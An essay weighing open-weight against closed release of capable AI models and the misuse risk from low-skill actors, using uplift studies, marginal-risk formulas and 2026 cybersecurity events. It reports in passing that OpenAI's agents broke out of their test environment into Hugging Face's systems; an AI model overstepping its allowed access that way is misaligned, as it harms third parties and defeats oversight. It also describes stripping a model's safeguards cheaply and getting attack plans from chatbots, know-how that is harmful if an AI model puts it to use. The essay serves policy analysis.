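# Open access to capable AI models and the risk of misuse by low-skill actors

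## Open weights, free chatbots and how misuse risk is reckoned

Capable AI models reach the public mainly as free chatbots or as open-weight models. A company runs a free chatbot on its own computers and lets anyone use it. An open-weight model is published as a file that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer knowing. Either way, people with no training in chemistry or network security can get detailed help with both, and a few of those people want to hurt someone. How much the help matters to them is disputed, as is how much danger open-weight models add when free chatbots already exist. Some researchers and companies would keep the most capable models closed, so that people could use them only through a service the developer controls. Others would publish them, and a third group would publish them once the models meet certain conditions.

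### What a developer gives away

A model is a very large network of simple units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful answers. The weights contain what the model has learned, so whoever has a copy of them has the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

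The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways to release a model by openness, from keeping it in-house to publishing its weights. A developer may keep a model to itself or give access only to chosen partners. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Free chatbots belong to the next step, in which people use the model through an app or website, free or by subscription. A developer may also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and some developers let API customers train the model further for their own purposes. In all of these cases the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can refuse a request, ban a user, fix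 a weakness or withdraw the model, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

One model can be available at several levels of access at once. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its app and API in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro announcement promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a public library of models. Moonshot can shut down its own chatbot, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that others have downloaded. Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will look for a copy elsewhere.

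People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software normally comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on users. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions. Moonshot, for instance, wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* therefore treats openness as a spectrum, since developers can release or restrict each component separately. The distinction matters little for misuse, because running or altering a model requires the weights but not the training data, and a licence does little to stop someone already planning a crime. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as proof of how hard it is to enforce limits on who may use a set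 of weights (*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*).

### What it takes to run a large model

Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. According to the rental company Vast.ai, in *Kimi K3*, that model's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format, and K3.1 Pro is the same size. Only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are active at any one step, which saves computation, but the machine still has to hold them all. AMD, which sells the chips, says a single server with eight of its data-centre processors can hold Kimi K3. Moonshot's launch post for the model recommends 64 or more processors for efficiency. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a new class of desktops and laptops designed for running AI at home, the better versions of which have 128 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth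 of what Kimi K3 needs. People at home run smaller models, which are generally weaker.

People who don't own the necessary hardware can rent processors and install the model on them, which avoids the purchase price but still requires the technical work. They can also use a third-party host, a company that has already installed the model and charges by use. Kapoor and colleagues observe that in either case the developer does not see this activity by default. A dedicated host, however, knows which models it is serving and could choose to police them.

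Hosted use is cheap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, tests models by letting them attack simulated computer networks, and the costs in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* are lower than one might guess. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. (The cheaper model also got less far.)

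Money is a large obstacle for someone who wants to run the strongest open model on private hardware. To get full privacy, that person must either pay for a server or settle for a weaker model. Using a hosting company is easy and nearly free, but the company handles the user's requests and may keep records of them.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. This is a serious concern for small models, but ordinary users still lack the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so they could use an altered copy only if somebody hosted it.

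### Low skill, and compared with what

In this debate, a low-skill actor is someone who wants to do harm but lacks the training the task has normally required. Researchers can hardly recruit such people, so they instead study novices, who are volunteers without expertise in the task.

Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published as of April 2026 and found no common definition of a low-skill actor. For biological and chemical weapons, the Emirati company G42 refers to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example. Someone with a biology degree knows much more biology than someone who has taken one introductory course, so two companies could test the same model on "novices", get opposite results, and both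 be right. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no description of the people they are guarding against.

Zhang also distinguishes two skills that a "novice" may lack: knowledge of the harmful subject and ability with AI systems. Of the five tiers of AI ability, the lowest is typing requests into an existing service, the second is running a model oneself, and the fourth is changing a model's weights. A trained chemist may be on the lowest tier and a good programmer may know no chemistry, but either can use a free chatbot, which requires almost no skill.

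Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the internet and other existing tools alone. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI and the rest to use ordinary web search, then compare their results. The second group needs internet access because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of facts that anyone could look up. The result still depends on whom the researchers recruit, how much time they allow and which tasks they set.

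Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk that an open model brings beyond closed models and existing technology. A model can give a novice a great deal of uplift but carry little marginal risk if a free chatbot would have given the same help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the size of the marginal risk in practice among the field's uncertainties. Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases add up. If each release raises risk by 3% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but after ten releases the risk is 34% higher.

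### The stages of a harmful project

Specialists divide the long path from wanting to do harm to doing it into stages. The best-known scheme in computer security, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, has seven, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's aim. Five broader stages are enough for most kinds of crime, and they show where a model that only produces text differs from an AI agent, which uses tools and carries out many steps by itself.

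| Stage | A model that only produces text | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The motive is the person's own, though easy help may tempt more people to try | Much the same, with less effort to put them off |
| Knowledge | Explains, plans and answers follow-up questions | Also searches and reads by itself |
| Practical skill | Gives advice on problems the person can describe | Can replace the person's skill if the work happens on a computer |
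| Materials | Gives information only | Can deal with online services, subject to sellers' checks |
| Execution | Gives advice only | Can carry out digital steps; physical ones remain with the person |

Much of the argument about biology concerns practical skill. Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned through repeated practice and is hard to convey in written instructions. Zhang draws on Ouagrham-Gormley's research, which identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A novice who notices a problem with an experiment and can describe it can use a chatbot to find out what probably went wrong, but cannot get hands-on skill from it. Obtaining materials is a separate hurdle, since companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check what a customer is asking for.

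The materials for computer crime are a computer and an internet connection, and an AI agent can do the skilled work as well as explain it. AISI tests models on simulated networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model has to plan and perform the steps on its own. The simulation has no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence that the model could attack a well-guarded company successfully. Making a sexual deepfake involves almost no separate stages, because the material is a photograph and the image generator's output is itself harmful.

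A project has to get through every stage, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. In an invented example, an untrained person who has decided to act has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 10% chance of managing the practical work, a 40% chance of obtaining the materials and a 50% chance of carrying out the final act. The whole project then has a 1% chance of success. A chatbot that raises the first figure from 50% to 70% raises the total to 1.4%, and even perfect knowledge would raise it only to 2%. Help that made both knowledge and practical skill certain would raise it to 20%. (This ignores the fact that real people can retry a failed stage.) How much AI helps a low-skill actor therefore depends heavily on whether it helps with the stage at which that actor would have failed.

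### A simple reckoning

Those figures can go into a formula for the total harm. It is an illustration, and none of its inputs is an estimate of anything real:

**expected successes = attempts × [p0 + s(p1 − p0)]**

Here p0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, p1 is the chance with full AI help, and s is the share of would-be attackers who get that help. The expression in brackets is the average success rate, since the share s succeeds at the rate p1 and everyone else at the rate p0. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts and p0 is 1%. Suppose also that safeguards on closed models turn away half of the people who ask, so s is 0.5, and that open weights help everyone, so s is 1.

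| Chance with full help (p1) | No AI | Closed models only | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 20% | 10 | 105 | 200 |

Marginal risk is the difference between the last two columns. It is 2 extra successes in the first row and 95 in the second, although the safeguards are equally good in both. Two people who agree about how well chatbots refuse dangerous requests can still differ nearly fifty-fold in their estimates of the risk that open release adds, because they disagree about p1. If people can easily get round the safeguards on closed models, s is already close to 1 before anyone publishes any weights, and there is little marginal risk however high p1 is.

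Setting s at 1 for open models overstates their risk, because the largest ones are hard to run. If only 70% of would-be attackers could run one, the 200 in the second row would fall to 143. Using the same p1 for open and closed models also overstates the risk from open models for as long as they are weaker than closed ones.

The number of attempts could also rise above 1,000, because people who would never have started may do so once help is easy to get. These extra attempts can add more successes than better odds do. If open weights raise the number of attempts to 1,500 and p1 is 1.4%, there are 21 successes instead of 14. Better odds added 4 successes to the original 10, and the extra attempts add another 7.

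Defences can shift the result the other way. If open release let defenders find and repair weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, and this cut p1 from 20% to 10%, open release would produce 100 successes, slightly fewer than the 105 under closed models without those repairs. Much of the case for openness in computer security rests on the hope that defenders will benefit in this way. The argument is harder to apply to biology, where a defence may mean a vaccine or a new rule for suppliers and can take years.

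The three positions differ on these quantities. Those who would keep the most capable weights closed think that p1 is high or soon will be, and that safeguards keep s well below 1. Supporters of open release tend to doubt one or both, and expect more from defenders. Those who want conditions on release think that p1 varies so much between models that someone should measure it before each release. The formula does not include how much harm a success causes, which matters when the same calculation covers both a thousand small frauds and a single epidemic.

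## The case for keeping the most capable weights closed

People who want the most capable weights to stay closed believe that at some level of ability, a model becomes too useful to terrorists and criminal hackers for anyone to publish it. They seldom object to open-weight models in general. They argue that far more people want to do grave harm than are able to, and that most of them lack the skill, which a model that explains, plans and troubleshoots can supply. They also argue that because nobody can recall published weights, a single developer who misjudges a model's danger can make it available to everyone and cannot correct the mistake. A single user may then be enough to cause an epidemic.

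### Skill as the barrier

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), researchers at MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made an early version of this case in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. If one person in a million would start an epidemic if able to (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one), the expected number of such people among the 30,000 is 0.03. If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30.

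That calculation treats skill and motive as unrelated, which they may not be. Years of scientific training might weed out violent people, in which case the figure of 30 would understate the danger from the newly skilled. But people drawn to mass murder may mostly be too impatient or disorganised to finish a long technical project, even with good help.

Gopal and colleagues compare a capable model to an expert tutor and reason that if it makes honest biologists more productive, it can presumably guide malicious people too. To see what happens without safeguards, they recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and had them ask two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One version had Meta's safeguards and the other had been altered to remove them. Participants were told to make their pretended malicious intentions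 obvious, so that the original model's refusals would stand in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

The original model almost always refused to help, while the altered copy nearly always tried to. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information the task required, though one came very close. Altering the model cost about $200, while the researchers estimate that training one like it from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million.

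The experiment is good evidence that a developer's safeguards stop being effective once a model's weights are published. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because it had no comparison group using only web search, and someone with a plan would still have much to do to produce a virus. Later randomised trials are a better guide to uplift.

Closed models have a further advantage against computer crime. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used a hosted model left a record with the company. If anyone discovered them later, their methods and targets would be in the logs. Saxe thinks this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents until June 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a model they could run in private.

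Some skills still pass mainly from person to person. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and they attribute what has spread from conflict zones so far to human skill, not AI. But they expect AI planning help to increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed. They caution that they are judging the direction of the change and that readers should not infer a large effect.

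### If the information is already public

Gopal and colleagues argue that the hard part of using dangerous information is selecting the relevant pieces, combining them and working out what has gone wrong, and that a model makes this easier for people who could not do it alone. This is their response to the common objection that anyone can find the information online or in a library. They accept that public sources contain enough for someone with the right background. They also think that more people will try a project if it looks feasible.

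The researchers' own experiment supports part of this reply. When they questioned the altered model themselves, they got through the easiest route in about 30 minutes because they could recognise and ignore its false answers. Participants using the same model lost a lot of time to invented references and wrong facts. The researchers' expertise was therefore largely knowing which answers to disregard, and the 2023 model could not give novices that knowledge. The reply becomes stronger as models make fewer mistakes.

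### If few people want mass harm

Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to kill thousands of strangers, and that those who do are rarely competent. No reliable count of such people exists. There is better evidence that violent groups will use whatever AI they can get. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke think tools that ease planning are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, because both are highly decentralised and inspire attackers who act in their name.

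None of this means that these groups are trying to start epidemics. Broekaret and Clarke themselves expect "current narratives of pandemonium" to age badly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among its most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) asks AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

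The objection is serious for anyone who predicts frequent attacks. It weakens the case for closure less in biology, where the argument involves a handful of would-be attackers at most. But that argument then depends on how bad a single successful attack would be, and on whether AI would really enable one of those few people to complete the practical work.

### Deciding when a mistake is permanent

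The argument from irreversibility can justify holding a model back even if it is probably harmless. In an example with invented figures, a model will be useful for five years, until better ones replace it, and publishing its weights brings benefits worth 10 units a year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the open copies also do 60 units of damage a year. One more year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous.

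| Choice | Result if harmless (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 50 | −250 | 20 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if harmless | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Publish now and recall after a year if dangerous | 50 | −50 | 40 |

Waiting has an expected value 16 units higher than publishing now, because it gives up one year's benefit but avoids the bad outcome. A developer who only weighed benefits against expected damage would still publish now, since the expected value of doing so is positive. If a recall were possible, publishing now would be the best choice. A company that runs a hosted chatbot is roughly in that position, but a developer that publishes weights has only the options in the first two rows.

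Developers sometimes misjudge their models. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted afterwards that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). Because OpenAI still held the weights, it could strengthen its safety requirements.

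Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find software flaws. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended the model to become so much better at building exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. On one test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anything Z.ai learned about the model after publishing the weights would come too late to withhold them.

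The argument depends on learning something during the delay. In the example, a developer who waited a year, learned nothing and published anyway would end up with 16 units, compared with 20 from publishing at once. It is far from clear that testing can show whether a model is safe to release. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe "deep ambiguity" in estimates of catastrophic harm from AI, because analysts have not thought of many of the risks. A model may pass every test because nobody tested for the right thing. That is a reason for caution, but it could justify withholding any model indefinitely, so supporters of closure need to specify what evidence would persuade them to release one.

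### One release is enough

Each developer decides only about its own model, but a single release makes the capability available to everyone. If ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of rightly holding it back, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The developer most optimistic about safety in effect decides for all the others, even if most of them judge well. People who take this argument seriously therefore tend to want rules that bind every developer.

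In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, only to selected defenders. By late September, Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind and lacked meaningful safeguards. Limiting access to Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of about five months, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

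Opponents argue that if one release is enough to enable misuse, restraint by everyone else only delays it. A commentator in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on tightening security. Despite the alarm about GLM-5.2, Saxe also wants to spread AI quickly among defenders, even if some attackers gain access to closed models too.

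The best answer supporters of closure have is that very few organisations can train such models. Gopal and colleagues contrast the millions of dollars it costs to train a large model with the few hundred it costs to alter one. Governments would have to reach agreement among a small number of developers, whereas after a release they would have to watch an unlimited number of users. Such an agreement would need to include China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, and that political obstacle remains. Without an agreement, closure only delays access, and its value depends on what defenders can get done in that time.

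### The weight of a single catastrophe

Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity. When severity is enormous, a tiny change in the chance of success matters. Suppose releasing a model's weights raised the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by one hundredth of a percentage point. Expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, although most likely no such epidemic would occur for decades. A long period without one would therefore be weak evidence that the release had been safe.

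This reasoning is strongest in biology, because a disease spreads beyond its first victims. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the Covid-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. They compare powerful models to nuclear reactors, which societies do not open to everyone even though wider experimentation might improve them. They argue that once a technology is destructive enough, the benefits of open access no longer justify the misuse that will predictably follow.

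The same researchers chose the 1918 virus for their experiment because people now have immunity to its descendants, and they estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread. They also wrote that the scientific literature of the time described no virus particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if released, apart from smallpox, which terrorists could hardly obtain. Their worst case thus required further discoveries in biology as well as better models.

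Multiplying by millions of deaths can make almost any probability look important, even an invented one. The argument from catastrophe is convincing only if there is good reason to think that open release raises the probability at all, and showing that requires evidence about practical skill and materials. Kempkey and colleagues note that physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain even when AI improves the plan. Open models may also help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, and a fair calculation would count the lives those save.

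### Who holds the position, and how far

Gopal and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, but that future ones would be. They proposed liability rather than a ban. Developers who release weights, or fail to protect them from theft, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that their model helps to cause, whoever commits the act. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear a stricter form of this liability. Developers would have to carry insurance, with premiums that rise with the model's biological abilities, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra. Insurers and the testers they trust would largely decide which models are safe enough to publish. This assumes that someone can price the risk of an event that has never happened.

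Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their most capable hacking models and warn about other companies' open ones. In August 2026 Brockman wrote that the next open-weight release seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but he asked organisations to improve their defences and proposed no limit on publishing weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for equipping defenders before offensive abilities "become widely available", which assumes that they will. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but also that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. Both companies are arguing for giving defenders a head start. They also sell access to closed models and compete with Z.ai, so they would gain commercially from limits on open release.

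*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction from April that the fallout from the spread of hacking abilities "could be severe". Lambert, who favours open models, had written that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed in October. Lambert still largely stands by the earlier view, but is "nervous about it".

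*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, contains a more formal set of forecasts. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work back to its causes. Juelich and three co-authors look for those causes in the mistakes of developers, distributors and governments. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

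Stephen Casper, one of the four, explained some of their thinking in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects that a very large attack will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

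The forecast could also come true without an open-weight model. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from the hosted chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Gopal and colleagues allowed for this in 2023, when they called keeping weights closed "necessary – but not sufficient".

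## The case for open release

People who favour open release think that anyone who wants to restrict published weights should first show that the weights add to the danger from what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out the most careful version of this demand in a paper in February 2024. The paper has 25 authors, mostly academics, though a few worked for companies with a commercial interest in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face. In a summary of the paper, they call the Boston experiment by Gopal and colleagues "a cautionary tale" because it included no comparison with ordinary web search. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

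Supporters of openness also claim that open models provide benefits that closed ones cannot, and that society has better places to stop misuse than the model. Both claims would matter even if open weights proved somewhat dangerous, because they affect whether the danger is worth accepting.

### Working out marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues identify five ways in which open models differ from closed ones: more people can access them, users can modify them and run them privately, and developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. Because users can run these models privately, a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company, but a criminal can also use one without being observed.

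"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for judging the danger of releasing a model openly, adapted from a method that security specialists use to analyse threats. One of its examples is a model that searches software for flaws.

| Step | Question | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
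| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and one good flaw is enough for them |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of security, defenders who run the same tools first, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of criminals succeeding this way with an open model |
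| Ease of defence | Can society adapt? | Yes: AI also improves software testing, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low based on these answers. They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For instance, Gopal and colleagues did not cover the existing risk, the marginal risk, the ease of defence or their own uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study can still be right. But such a study cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk of misuse.

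The method does not always support open release. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail too. Completing all six steps does not settle whether to publish a model, because the method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot address unforeseen dangers.

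### How the cybersecurity example has aged

By late 2026, open models had become good at the task in the example. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on building exploits. Lambert recounts that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

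The first assumption, that defenders keep the better tools, still holds for some defenders. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore had a lead of only months. But volunteers who maintain a small piece of software and haven't been admitted to any restricted programme may get a strong security model on the same day as attackers.

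It is harder to tell whether defenders are investing enough. A commentator in Lawfare wanted the government to find out whether software companies were repairing the flaws that models had found. During the wave of serious flaws in October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, but it could equally mean that the system was near its limit.

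The balance between attack and defence may also be changing. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

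Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that a request to find flaws is not in itself misuse, so a company with a closed model may struggle to tell an attacker from someone checking their own software. This limits how much safety a closed model provides, however capable it becomes. That observation has held up better than the paper's verdict of low marginal risk, which rested on assumptions that are now doubtful and would need a new analysis before being applied to current models.

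### What open weights are good for

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts supporters of open models by motive. Some investors and companies expect to profit, scientists want models they can study, and others fear that a few firms will gain too much power. A fourth group follows the free software movement of the 1980s, which holds that people should control the programs they use and be able to run them for any purpose. This last argument doesn't rest on an estimate of risk, so evidence about misuse is unlikely to change the minds of people who accept it.

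Scientists have the most specific case for open release. Much research on how models work internally, and on how they fail, requires the weights. Nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company retires it, and the safety filters on hosted models can block legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used unfiltered models to simulate human behaviour, because real human behaviour includes abusive speech. But tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data as well as the weights.

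The economic benefits are more doubtful. A firm that builds on an open model avoids the cost of training one, and it can adapt the model to confidential data without sharing that data. More firms can then compete to sell AI products, but they still depend on the same few chipmakers. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, adds that chips are so scarce that the companies hosting open models hardly compete on price. The licences of Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open narrow the benefit further by requiring large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

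The worry about power became more concrete in June 2026. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Amazon alerted the White House to a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that applied to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic found compliance so complicated that it withdrew both products entirely. Customers lost access through no fault of their own, whereas people with a downloaded model would have kept it. Supporters of closed models can cite the same episode, because Anthropic could withdraw a model with a known weakness.

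Kapoor and colleagues see a related danger in everyone relying on the same few models. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that left a large share of the world's computers vulnerable at once. If users adapt open models in different ways, fewer of their systems may fail together. This benefit shrinks if they all start from the same open model and its weaknesses remain after they adapt it.

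Open models can also give security tools to organisations that restricted programmes leave out. In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* suggested that organisations might adapt an open model nearly as capable as Mythos to strengthen their own software. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firm Graphistry said two months later that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for such near-frontier work. The DeepLearning.AI letter *when guardrails go wrong* presents the accidental attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

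### Stopping misuse further along

A harmful project can still fail at many points after someone gets help from a model. Email providers filter fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. Software makers can fix flaws, platforms can take down images and police can arrest people. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to consider all of these defenses before proposing limits on models. In biology, they suspect that access to information may not be the main barrier and that the stronger safeguards apply at later stages.

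These defences work against people with an open model, a closed model or no AI at all. In the hypothetical project described earlier, the chance of success rose from 1% to 20% when AI supplied all the knowledge and practical skill. If checks by sellers cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 40% to 4%, the chance of success would fall from 20% to 2%. Safeguards on closed models that turn away half of would-be attackers would, by themselves, only lower the average success rate to about 10%.

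With the sellers' checks in place, the same safeguards would lower the success rate from 2% to about 1%. Closing the models would still help, but it would prevent only a tenth as many successes as without the checks. The most useful form of the argument is probably that the better the other defences are, the less there is to gain from keeping weights closed.

The case for open release does little to address areas where the other defences are poor. A buyer refused by nine suppliers may find a tenth who asks no questions, just as one careless developer can undo the restraint of the rest. Some software will never be fixed. Police usually act after a crime, which is too late if the crime starts an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues themselves worry that AI-generated child abuse images may overwhelm investigators.

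Downstream defences cost suppliers, platforms and taxpayers money, while a developer who publishes weights bears little of the expense. The liability that Gopal and colleagues proposed would shift some of that expense to developers. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of open models could hardly meet obligations for what others do with them, since they have almost no means of monitoring or preventing it. The objection is accurate, but people who want weights closed see that inability as the problem.

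### Lambert and the "more or less fine" claim

Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. Lambert based this on the quiet month or so since the release of the weights of GLM-5.3, a model Lambert considered as capable as Mythos. There would have been more attacks, Lambert wrote, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert added that critics of open weights were "set up to be wrong" because they had made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cripple important computer systems.

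GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened after an accidental release in April. Defenders with Mythos Preview had been repairing software for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and they would have had no such lead in April. Interconnects itself said in April that how much could be repaired during a period of private access was a major uncertainty. A month is also a short time to look for damage, because victims may discover a break-in long after it happens.

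A wave of critical flaws and reported break-ins followed, and some called it Black October. On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with the model evaluator Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. Lambert answered in writing five days later.

Lambert gave up the word "fine", at least as reassurance. In the post, Lambert accepts that software companies face an expensive and forced change in how they work, and that the earlier post should have given more credit to safety researchers who had soberly predicted a period of instability. Lambert still thought "fine" suited readers who already expected serious trouble, but found it too mild for everyone else.

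Lambert kept the rest of the position and still expected an acceleration rather than a collapse, for several reasons. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the website. Criminal groups also resemble businesses with settled methods, so a gang that makes its money from fraudulent emails will not necessarily start building exploits because a new flaw has appeared. Lambert also suspected that most companies would adopt open models faster than attackers, who tend to have less money, and that closed models were finding most of the new flaws, though Lambert attached "very high error bars" to the last guess.

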